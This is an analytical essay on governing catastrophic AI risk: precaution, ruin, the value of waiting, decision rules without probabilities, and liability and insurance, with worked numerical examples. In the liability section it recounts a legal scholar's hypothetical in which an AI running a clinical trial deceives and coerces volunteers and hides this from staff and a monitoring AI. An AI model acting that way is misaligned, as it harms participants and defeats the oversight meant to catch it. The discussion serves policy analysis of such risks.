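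Loss of control over AI could fit almost any of the risk classes. Bourgon thinks it is the default outcome of the present race, which would make it a Cassandra risk, the class for large and likely harms that arrive after a delay. Someone who agrees with Arkoudas that fears about technology usually turn out exaggerated might choose Medusa. An analyst who is sure the result would be extinction but has no idea how probable it is would choose Cyclops. Someone who stresses that software spreads across borders and that people might never regain control would choose Pandora. Pythia, which calls for a precautionary strategy, seems to fit current opinion best, because experts disagree about both the probability and how much people would lose.

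Defending any of these placements requires first taking a position on probability and severity, which were already in dispute. The scheme also leads to odd advice for someone with Bourgon's beliefs. The Cassandra strategy is to raise awareness and strengthen long-term responsibility, which is much milder than the halt he wants. He would do better to argue that likely extinction lies in the intolerable area, where officials should stop the activity. He could make that argument from how likely extinction is and how bad it would be, without using any of the six classes.

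Klinke and Renn also expected risks to change class. Research can turn a Pythia risk into a Cyclops or Damocles risk, and good management can bring it into the normal area. Their classes describe what people currently know and can do about a danger, which may reveal little about the lasting nature of a technology. A witness who says that AI "is different in kind" usually seems to mean a more permanent difference.

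The scheme gives two main reasons for distrusting the product of probability and damage outside the normal area. Some damage is irreversible, and some risks have unknown probabilities. Other writers have developed both reasons much further.

### Irreversibility as ruin

A gambler who loses everything can't win it back, because he has nothing left to bet. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases its case for precaution on this fact. The paper uses "ruin" for any loss from which a system cannot recover. Mathematically, ruin is an absorbing barrier, meaning that a process that reaches it stops there permanently, however good its prospects were.

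A small chance of ruin becomes a large one if it is repeated enough times. If the probability of ruin is p each year, the probability of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. At 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of surviving ten thousand exposures is also about 37 percent. Someone who accepts such a risk because it is small has the same reason to accept it again, and will almost certainly be ruined if they keep doing so. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

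The arithmetic is right and shows a real mistake. A regulator who approves a 1 percent risk of ruin every year, looking only at the current year, will accept a 63 percent chance of ruin over a century without noticing. But the mistake is in looking at too short a period, and calculating expected harm over the whole century corrects it.

The conclusion also depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the chance of ruin is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent. This matters for AI because people disagree about whether the danger will last. Some expect one dangerous transition, after which people either have reliable methods of control or do not. Others expect each new system to bring the danger back. We would probably survive a single transition with a 1 percent risk, but if every new system carried that risk,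 ruin would become nearly certain over time.

Risk B's $10 trillion cost is around a tenth of what the world produces in a year. That would be a terrible loss, but people could recover from it, so it is not ruin in this sense. Extinction would be ruin, so the argument applies to the extinction Bourgon fears but not to every very large AI accident.

Taleb and his co-authors have a second argument that would be a stronger objection to the expected-harm view. They measure harm as total destruction over time, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite harm. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that cost–benefit analysis no longer applies.

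They reserve this treatment for harm that could spread through the whole world. They would leave small-scale nuclear energy to cost–benefit analysis because its accidents are local and well studied, though they would worry about it on a very large scale. They also exclude vaccines from the principle but apply it to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and are eaten by almost everyone. In such cases, whoever proposes the activity would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. Klinke and Renn likewise gave nuclear power a risk-based strategy and some modified crops a precautionary one.

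If extinction counts as an infinite loss, policies that leave any chance of it cannot be compared by expected loss. Suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction without a law, and that the law would reduce this to one in a million. The expected loss is infinite either way, so it gives no reason to prefer the law. A government could instead minimise the chance of extinction before considering anything else, but it would then have to give up any amount of welfare, if necessary, to reduce that chance from one in a million to 0.99 in a million.

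Taleb and his co-authors don't consistently treat ruin as an infinite harm. They say that some risks are practically zero, and that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is "not quite worrisome". If the harm were infinite, both probabilities would be intolerable. They also answer the complaint that people overreact to small probabilities by saying that probability and consequence "should be multiplied together". So in practice they ignore ruin below some level of probability, and somebody has to judge whether a given danger is above it.

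People who treat extinction as an infinite loss could get most of what they want by treating it as a very large finite one. With the discounting in the Australian Treasury lecture, the whole future is worth about 33 years of present welfare. Even without discounting, the loss is finite if other dangers would eventually end humanity anyway. For example, if those dangers give humanity a one-in-10,000 chance of ending each year, its average remaining future is about 10,000 years. A one-in-a-million chance of losing that future is an expected loss of 0.01 years of welfare, so it would be worth giving up as much as 1 percent of the world's welfare for a year to remove the chance. A finite loss can therefore justify a large sacrifice to remove a small risk, and it still lets a government judge which of two helpful laws is better.

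Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary principle only to harm that threatens the whole system. To the familiar objection that nothing is perfectly safe, so a cautious person could never cross the road, they reply that the principle doesn't apply there because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to other pedestrians. This restriction also answers Sunstein's complaint about a precautionary principle that forbids every option, but only if one option could lead to ruin and the other couldn't. Advanced AI may not meet that condition. It might cause extinction, but a world without it might be less able to stop an engineered pandemic.

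In such cases, they recommend removing a source of danger over adding a new safeguard, because new interventions have side effects that nobody foresees. They compare using modified crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is persuasive when the alternative is poverty, which people can escape in other ways. If the alternative also carries a chance of extinction, a legislator has to consider which chance is larger.

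### Irreversibility as a reason to wait

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, gave an economic reason for taking extra care with irreversible choices. They showed that waiting can be valuable because it lets people learn before they commit themselves. Economists call this gain quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost–benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government can turn into farmland now or leave standing for now. The government knows what the farmland would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because the trees may contain valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest is irreversible. A simple cost–benefit analysis compares clearing it now with preserving it forever, which leaves out the option of waiting to find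 out what the forest is worth before deciding.

The same reasoning works for an AI system. Suppose that deploying it now brings a gain of 10 units of welfare, but has a 20 percent chance of also causing an irreversible loss of 40. The developers could instead wait until research shows whether the system is safe. Waiting delays the benefits, so a safe system would then bring only 9, and nobody would deploy an unsafe one.

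| Choice | If the system is safe (80 percent) | If it is unsafe (20 percent) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 | 10 − 40 = −30 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 9 | 0 | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw if unsafe | 10 | −2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 |

If the loss is irreversible, waiting is better, with an expected value of 7.2 against 2 for deploying now. If the developers could withdraw a bad system at a net loss of only 2, the expected value of deploying now rises to 7.6, which makes it the better choice. The calculation accounts for reversibility without putting the system in a special class. As the OECD chapter points out, the decision rule "is still based on expected values".

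Quasi-option value is the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate choice, or 5.2 in the irreversible case. An analyst who has already listed waiting among the policies has counted it, so irreversibility is no reason to add it again. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook that says such a decision maker has no reason to calculate it separately.

In the same example, with the other figures unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance of disaster is above one in 31, or about 3 percent. At a 20 percent chance, waiting would still be better even if delay used up nearly three quarters of the benefit from a safe system. A legislator who accepts these assumptions can therefore support a pause without thinking disaster is likely.

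But waiting helps only if the developers learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land, which he called "independent learning". For example, researchers can study a forest's plants while the forest stands. The assumption is much less secure for AI, because some problems may show up only after many people use a system.

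Suppose that research during the delay never raises a false alarm but finds only some of the unsafe systems. If it finds none, the developers will deploy later with the same 20 percent chance of disaster, and waiting is worth 1, compared with 2 for deploying at once. If it finds half of them, waiting is worth 4.1. The two choices are equally good when research finds about 16 percent. So even fairly poor research would justify the delay in this example, but a delay without any useful research would be worse than deploying at once.

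In the OECD model, waiting is also better than preserving the forest forever as long as there is some chance that the forest will prove less valuable than the farmland, because a government that waits can still choose preservation later. By the same logic, a pause that ends once people can show a system is safe is better than a permanent ban. Bourgon's proposed coalition, which would end once scientists agreed on safety, is closer to waiting than to a permanent ban. A legislator might still prefer a permanent ban if a temporary one seemed likely to end too early under commercial pressure.

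Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter describes governments that put off climate policy to avoid spending money they could never recover, while the planet goes on warming. If AI development pauses, patients may die because a drug came too late. While one country waits, another may deploy the same system and expose everyone to the same danger. If that were certain, waiting would give up the benefits without preventing the harm.

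Laws are also hard to reverse. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that governments rarely remove regulations, so regulating early has some of the features of an irreversible investment. This supports giving an AI law an expiry date or requiring its review, but it doesn't show that governments should leave AI alone. A bad licensing law may last for decades and cost a great deal, but a later parliament could repeal it, whereas extinction would be permanent.

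There is little evidence about how large these effects are in practice. The OECD chapter reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found a large effect. The chance to learn more before committing to the improvements was worth more than 75 percent of what people would pay for them. Neither result transfers to AI, where the possible loss is far larger and nobody knows how quickly research will reduce the uncertainty.

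### When nobody can supply a probability

An analyst can account for an irreversible loss by giving it a very large value, or by modeling the choice that leads to it as one that can't be undone. A missing probability is harder to handle, because calculating expected loss requires multiplying each loss by its probability.

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 for separating measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Many economists reject the distinction, since anyone can state a personal probability if pressed. Sunstein thinks it is real and may apply to AI. He borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but nobody would think of acting on that number.

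Defenders of expected harm can reply that every decision implies a probability. Licensing prevents 30 percent of Risk B for $2 million a year, so a legislator who cares only about expected loss and votes against it is acting as if B's yearly probability were below about 0.67 in a million. This is true, and it is a useful check on people who say they have no view on the probability. But it gives the legislator no reason to believe that the probability is above or below that figure.

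Under maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, gives an example in which one option will either bring you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either bring you $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second option is plainly better.

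Gardiner defends the rule only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face other options with outcomes they could hardly accept. He takes these conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people don't organise their lives around fantasies.

Sunstein (2020) argues in *Maximin* that choosing the option with the least bad worst case is generally a bad idea for regulation, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he finds the rule attractive under four conditions. In two of them, ordinary cost–benefit analysis may already recommend removing the worst case, either because it is so bad or because it is both bad and probable enough. The third is a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme outcomes are more likely than usual, and an analyst who knows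 the distribution can include that in the calculation. Only the fourth, true ignorance of the probabilities, clearly needs a rule other than cost–benefit analysis.

AI may meet that condition, and people could hardly accept extinction. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because people who hope that AI will cure diseases or end poverty care very much about what they would give up. Sunstein warns that following maximin can mean giving up what he calls "miracles", extremely large benefits whose probabilities are also unknown. Bourgon's position would give up less than a ban on all AI, but it would still rule out whatever only a superintelligence could provide.

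Maximin can also rule out every option, or at least fail to choose between them. Deploying superintelligence could end in extinction, but so could banning it, if a state secretly built the system with fewer safeguards or a pandemic came that the system would have stopped. Because these worst outcomes are equally bad, maximin ranks the ban and deployment equally, even if extinction is a thousand times as likely under one of them.

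Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic might exclude the secret project or the pandemic. But sorting realistic threats from fanciful ones requires at least a rough sense of how probable they are, so a defender of maximin who uses this test no longer treats the probabilities as completely unknown.

### Using a range of probabilities

People who can't give a single probability can often give a range, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. Sunstein describes something similar as "bounded uncertainty", where people know only, say, that a probability is between 10 and 20 percent. He sees a continuum in which a range from 1.99 to 2 percent is almost the same as an ordinary known risk and a range from 1 to 99 percent is close to complete ignorance.

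To use a range, an analyst calculates each option's expected value at every probability within it. Suppose the AI system from the waiting example cannot be withdrawn, and experts agree only that the chance of disaster is between 1 and 30 percent.

| Choice | Expected value at 1 percent | Expected value at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 9.6 | −2 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 8.91 | 6.3 |
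| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better than never deploying at every probability in the range, so the permanent ban can be dropped. Maximin ranks the two equally, because the worst outcome of each is 0. If experts could show that the probability is at least 5 percent, waiting would also be better than deploying at every probability left in the range, and the choice wouldn't depend on the exact figure.

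Ranges also help when every option has the same worst outcome. Suppose the chance of extinction is between 1 and 10 percent if a government allows deployment, and between 0.01 and 0.1 percent if it bans deployment. The ban is then clearly safer, although its worst case is just as bad. The government could then weigh the extra safety against the benefits it would lose.

With the original range of 1 to 30 percent, deploying is better below about 3 percent and waiting is better above it, so the analyst needs a further rule to choose between them. Under a cautious rule, the analyst compares the lowest expected value of each option in the range. This is −2 for deploying and 6.3 for waiting, so the analyst waits. The rule is like maximin, but it uses the worst reasonable estimates rather than the worst imaginable outcomes.

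*The cautious rule has its own problem*, because the most pessimistic estimate controls the decision. The newsletter article *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* links this kind of reasoning to the "One Percent Doctrine", the post-2001 American idea that officials should treat a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack as a certainty. It warns that judging everything by the worst case makes it harder for people to change their minds. In the AI example, new evidence could convince nine experts out of ten that the danger is below 1 percent, but the rule would still recommend waiting if the tenth held out for 30 percent and the others accepted that estimate as reasonable. People would then have to decide which estimates belong in the range, and those who already fear or favour AI are likely to disagree about that too.

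This is still the best argument for going beyond a single figure for expected harm. Imagine two versions of Risk B. Scientists have good evidence that the first has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. For the second, they know only that the chance is between one in 10 million and one in 100,000. With the earlier weights of 90 percent on the low figure and 10 percent on the high one, the two versions have almost the same expected harm.

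The more expensive licence costs $4 million a year and cuts the risk by 30 percent. It would prevent $3 million of harm a year in the first version and about $3.3 million in the second, so a legislator who relies on averages should reject it in both. A legislator who uses the cautious rule would reject it in the first version but accept it in the second, because the expected loss at the top of the range is $100 million a year without the licence and $74 million with it, including the licence's cost. The two legislators agree on the evidence and the costs but disagree about how much caution ignorance justifies.

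Calculating expected loss can't settle that disagreement, because it is about whether to minimise expected loss. Decision theorists haven't settled it either, and Sunstein describes the end of his own essay as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from them. But the cautious rule, like maximin, would apply to any risk with such a wide range of estimates.

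## Liability and insurance when the loss exceeds what anyone can pay

A government that cannot agree on how likely a disaster is could leave that estimate to the firms that might cause it. Under tort law, a court measures harm after it has happened and orders whoever caused it to pay compensation. This gives firms a reason to estimate beforehand how much harm they are likely to do and what it would cost to prevent.

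Suppose one firm is responsible for Risk A and always has to pay for the harm. The firm can buy safety measures for $1 million a year each, and each one halves the remaining risk. The first measure saves $5 million a year in damages, the second $2.5 million and the third $1.25 million. A fourth would save only $625,000, so the firm stops at three. It spends $3 million a year on safety and expects to pay $1.25 million in damages. A government that wanted the lowest expected loss would choose the same three measures, because the firm pays for all the harm.

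The Harvard legal scholar Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the general rule. The best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

where x is what the firm spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss if an accident happens. A firm that always pays L in full will choose that level for its own sake.

The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Courts more often use negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If a court requires all three measures, the firm will buy them and owe nothing if harm still occurs. As Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, this can still leave too much risk. The firm doesn't pay for the remaining $1.25 million of harm, so it has too little reason to cut back on the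 activity that causes it. Negligence also requires courts to work out how much care was worth taking, while strict liability only requires them to determine the harm.

### Liability or safety regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares liability with safety rules that officials enforce directly. The choice depends on whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for all the harm, how likely firms are to escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. Suppose a firm is worth $50 billion and is responsible for both Risk A and Risk B.

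The firm's knowledge is one reason to use liability for accidents of type A. The firm sees about one a year and can learn which precautions work, and liability gives it a reason to use what it learns even if no official ever finds out. Nobody has seen an accident of type B, so although a developer probably knows its own AI system better than an official does, it may not know whether the yearly chance of disaster is one in a million or one in a thousand.

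Victims of A can usually sue, and courts can correct for the cases where victims can't. If victims identify the firm only a quarter of the time, under Shavell's method courts award four times the harm, so the firm's expected payment still equals the harm. Multiplying damages does not help with B, because the firm could not pay even the original sum.

Lawsuits are also expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. With three measures in place, suits over A would therefore cost at least another $1.25 million a year. In a typical century there would be no suits over B and so no legal costs, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. For this reason *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* rates tort law as the more effective method for very unlikely events. But it also lists tort law as less effective when firms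 are too poor to pay, and B is both very unlikely and more than the firm could pay for.

The firm's ability to pay makes the largest difference between the two risks. Before buying any safety measures, the firm expects to pay $10 million a year for A. If B happened, the firm would lose its $50 billion and the victims would bear the other $9.95 trillion. A one-in-a-million annual chance of losing $50 billion comes to $50,000 a year, so the firm expects to pay 1/200 as much for B as for A, although the expected harm is the same. The first safety measure would prevent $5 million a year of expected harm from B but save the firm only $25,000 a year, so the firm would not spend $1 million on it.

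Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. The problem predates AI. Shavell mentions nightclub fires, oil spills and harmful drugs, and imagines a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

A negligence rule reduces the problem somewhat, because a careful firm escapes liability completely. Suppose a measure that halves B costs $40,000 a year. Under strict liability the firm won't buy it, because it reduces the firm's expected liability by only $25,000. If a court applying a negligence rule would require the measure, buying it removes the whole $50,000 of expected liability, so the firm buys it. But under either rule, the firm won't buy a measure that costs $1 million a year, even though it would prevent $5 million of expected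 harm.

Managers may fear bankruptcy more than this arithmetic implies. But they would take as much care over B as over A only if they treated losing their company as 200 times worse than losing $50 billion.

Shavell considers several ways around the problem. A government could admit only firms with enough assets to pay for the worst accident. For Risk B that would amount to a ban, even on a firm willing to pay the full $10 million a year of expected harm, because no firm could pay $10 trillion. Courts could make a parent company pay, or prosecutors could threaten managers with prison. A tax avoids the problem more directly, because officials can base it on expected harm and collect it before any disaster. If the firm paid $10 million a year for B, and less as it made its system safer, it would buy the same three measures as for A. But officials would have to know how much each measure lowered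 a one-in-a-million probability.

Shavell concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally best, because regulators may lack knowledge and firms may lack money. As in the earlier example of liability and licensing, whether to add the second tool depends on its price.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024), a legal scholar at the University of Houston, argues that courts could charge firms in advance for disasters too large for them to pay for afterward. Courts would look for precursors, which are smaller failures or near misses with the same causes as a much larger one. When an AI system did modest harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the victims' ordinary compensation.

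In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, for a total of about $2 billion, which a firm worth $50 billion can pay.

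Not every dangerous deployment will lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, developers would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for every $2 billion of risk. Shavell's multiplier would correct this by raising the award to $20 billion. If only one in 25 did, the award would have to be $50 billion, all the firm has. If lawsuits were any rarer, the firm would be judgment-proof again.

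The same limit applies to Risk B. Courts could make the firm expect to pay the full $10 million a year only if precursors happened at least once every 5,000 years on average, or 200 times as often as the disaster. At that minimum rate, a manager who plans to leave in ten years would have only about a one in 500 chance of seeing a precursor before leaving, and might not worry about it.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of ordinary compensation, which in the clinical trial is 200. Weil thinks state courts and legislatures have the power to change both doctrines.

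The harder problem is that the award scales with the 0.2 percent estimate. If the jury put the chance at 2 percent, the award would be $20 billion, and at 0.02 percent it would be $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury will know more than a regulator did because it has seen how the system failed. That is fair, though a jury that has just heard a hundred victims testify may overestimate the danger. His plan therefore gives up an advantage of ordinary liability, under which a court can measure the harm without estimating a probability.

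Weil acknowledges that liability fails if disasters come without precursors, because there is then no smaller case in which to award the damages. Whether small AI failures foreshadow large ones is an empirical question, and Weil doesn't see strong reasons to expect that they won't. Liability could also fail if the cheapest way for firms to avoid small harms does little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer could train its system never to deceive trial volunteers without making it less likely to deceive people in other situations.

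Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues that liability is a poor way to pay for safety research, because one firm's discovery also helps its rivals. If research costing $30 million would cut expected damages by $10 million at each of five firms, it would save them $50 million in total, but no firm would spend $30 million to save itself $10 million. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for such work.

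Governments are also hard to deter with damages. Many are immune from such suits, and even when they waive immunity, officials respond more to politics than to money. If a state took over its leading AI laboratories, the threat of damages would lose most of its deterrent effect. Private developers could also move to countries with weaker liability, and victims may be unable to collect from a foreign firm with few assets where they live. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The case did not go ahead, but even this small case raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which law they should apply.

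### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which appeared a few months earlier in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. According to Weil, the three writers gave tort law an important but secondary role, as a "gap-filler" until governments introduced proper regulation. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, worried that strict liability would discourage innovation, and thought that courts might change the law too slowly.

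The main disagreement is about knowledge, the first of Shavell's conditions. Weil argues that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the laboratories building it do. Rules are good at making firms adopt established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no rule requires. He replies to concerns about innovation that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly instead of letting developers impose the risks on other people.

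Weil's argument about knowledge could lead to a different conclusion. He writes that no set of rules could ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above a certain capability level. A legislator who agrees with Bourgon would see that as a reason for the ban. A firm facing liability might also decide not to build such a model, but only if it expected to pay for the disaster. Ordinary damages give it little reason to expect that.

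To deal with slow courts and reckless developers, Weil asks legislatures to set the liability rules in advance and to require insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. He admits this is partly regulation. The requirement works much like a licence that an insurer grants, so the two sides are closer in practice than "centrepiece" and "gap-filler" suggest.

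Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since taken a harder position. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls tort liability inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse". He is troubled that society relies so heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks. Liability could plausibly make this worse, because a firm that investigates a danger and records its findings may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate the risks.

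### Harms with no clear defendant

A tort claim also requires a defendant. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observe that analysts usually divide AI risks into misuse, where people use a system to do wrong, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They add structural risk, where a technology changes people's situation and incentives so that harm becomes more likely even if every system works properly and nobody misuses one.

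Railways may have contributed to the First World War without malfunctioning. European armies depended on interlocking timetables, which forced governments to decide quickly and to mobilise completely or not at all, though historians still debate how much this mattered. AI could similarly make war more likely if it helped states track one another's nuclear missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might strike first in a crisis, perhaps without using any AI in the fighting.

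In an ordinary accident, one more careful engineer could have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many structural cases, the risk would stay about the same if one person or firm behaved differently. That is a serious obstacle for tort law, because a court cannot hold a party liable unless it caused the loss. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model that anyone can modify. Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, OpenAI responds by moving faster with less caution, and one of OpenAI's systems then does harm. Victims might sue OpenAI, but he thinks holding Meta liable would not be plausible. Bourgon's objection that liability does not remove the incentive to race is partly about this problem.

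A death can have a structural cause, such as competition, and still leave a company to sue, as when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody in 2018. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and that the company's new chief executive might cut their unit.

Structural harms also don't have to be enormous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count loss of privacy and job losses among them. If Risk A's $10 million a year came from harms like these, a firm might never owe damages, even though it could easily afford them.

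### When insurance reduces harm

Few firms that cannot pay for a loss would choose to buy enough insurance to cover it. A policy covering all of Risk B at a fair price would cost $10 million a year. Without insurance the firm expects to lose $50,000 a year, so 99.5 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell shows that such a firm would buy no insurance if it cared only about its expected wealth.

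A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see how much care the firm takes and set the premium accordingly, the firm would buy three safety measures, because they would lower its premium from $10 million to $1.25 million. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the firm has no financial reason to take any care. Shavell warns that it might then take less care than it would have taken uninsured, with its own assets at stake, a problem economists call moral hazard. With Risk B, insurance could reduce the firm's care only a little, because the uninsured firm already buys none of the $1 million measures.

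In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout asks when insurers overcome moral hazard well enough to reduce harm below the level that liability alone would achieve. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business with an interest in the answer, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

Trout argues that firms may be careless even without insurance because they can't pay for the harm, expect a government bailout, feel pressure from competitors or are too optimistic. An insurer can correct this, but it has to reduce carelessness more than its coverage adds to it, for example by inspecting clients, refusing to cover bad practices, leaving clients to pay part of each loss, or funding safety research. Trout also records cases where insurers failed to do this, including some that charged too little to win customers.

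He expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm bystanders, who, unlike a firm's customers, can't punish a dangerous product by not buying it. He finds several of these problems among frontier AI developers, who are racing for market share and have little reason to pay for safety research that rivals could copy.

Trout therefore proposes that a government require insurance only for catastrophic losses, in a way that encourages the few major developers to form a single specialised insurer. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its clients, so each developer would have money at stake in the others' safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, since that would leave the risk with the developer.

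### The nuclear precedent and AI insurance in 2026

Neither a single AI developer nor a mutual insurer formed by several could pay for a $10 trillion loss. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Weil summarises it, capped nuclear power producers' liability, required them to insure up to the cap, and left the public to bear any loss above it. Detailed safety regulation accompanied the cap. Tran notes that states sometimes insure the insurers against nuclear accidents, acting as reinsurers of last resort.

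Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil disagrees, arguing that officials know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to do this for advanced AI. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of catastrophe.

How much a cap would weaken deterrence depends on the size of the accident. With a $10 billion cap, the firm in the example would pay only a quarter of the damages from a $40 billion accident, though it could have paid them all. For Risk B, the cap would lower the firm's expected payment from $50,000 to $10,000 a year, which makes little difference when the expected harm is $10 million. Weil's objection is therefore strongest for large accidents that a firm could still afford. Tran also objects that public money may be harder to justify for AI than for vaccines or renewable energy, where the public benefit is clearer.

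Private insurers have only begun to deal with AI. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of their exposure is "silent coverage", meaning that existing policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes may cover AI losses that insurers did not price in. Insurers have started to write exclusions, which protect them but leave clients without cover. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous AI. The report's many contributors include people from insurers and AI laboratories, as well as Weil and Anderljung from the Lawfare exchange, but they do not necessarily all agree with everything in it.

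Insurers face two difficulties in pricing AI risk. They normally estimate future losses from past claims, but AI changes so quickly that old claims soon become a poor guide. Losses may also arrive together, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims totaling $100 million. If all the clients use one model and a defect affects them simultaneously, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. Expected claims are $100 million in both cases, but an insurer with $1 billion could almost certainly pay the independent claims, while the shared defect would bankrupt it.

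Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if they shared data on incidents and tested systems before insuring them. Even if the firm bought $10 billion of cover for Risk B, the insurance and its own assets would together pay only 0.6 percent of the loss. For disasters on that scale, Trout and colleagues suggest a dedicated mutual insurer, special liability laws, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

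Insurers could also make a disaster worse by leaving the market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they withdrew terrorism cover, which stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers similarly withdrew cover.

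### As losses outgrow assets

The example of the firm that bought three safety measures for Risk A can be extended to test whether liability stops working at a boundary. Every risk in the table has an expected harm of $10 million a year, but with each successive risk, a single disaster costs more and is less likely. Each measure still costs $1 million a year and halves the remaining risk, so a court applying a negligence standard requires three measures for every risk.

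| Cost of one disaster | Firm's expected payment per year before any measures | Measures bought under strict liability | Measures bought under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 billion | $10 million | 3 | 3 |
| $100 billion | $5 million | 2 | 3 |
| $200 billion | $2.5 million | 1 | 1 |
| $500 billion | $1 million | 0 | 0 |
| $10 trillion | $50,000 | 0 | 0 |

The firm's expected payment falls gradually once a disaster would cost more than the firm is worth, but its care falls in steps. Under strict liability, it gives up one safety measure at a time and buys none once a disaster would cost more than $250 billion. Under negligence, it keeps all three measures until a disaster would cost $125 billion, then drops to one because meeting the court's standard of care costs more than risking the damages. Shavell finds the same sudden drop in his general model.

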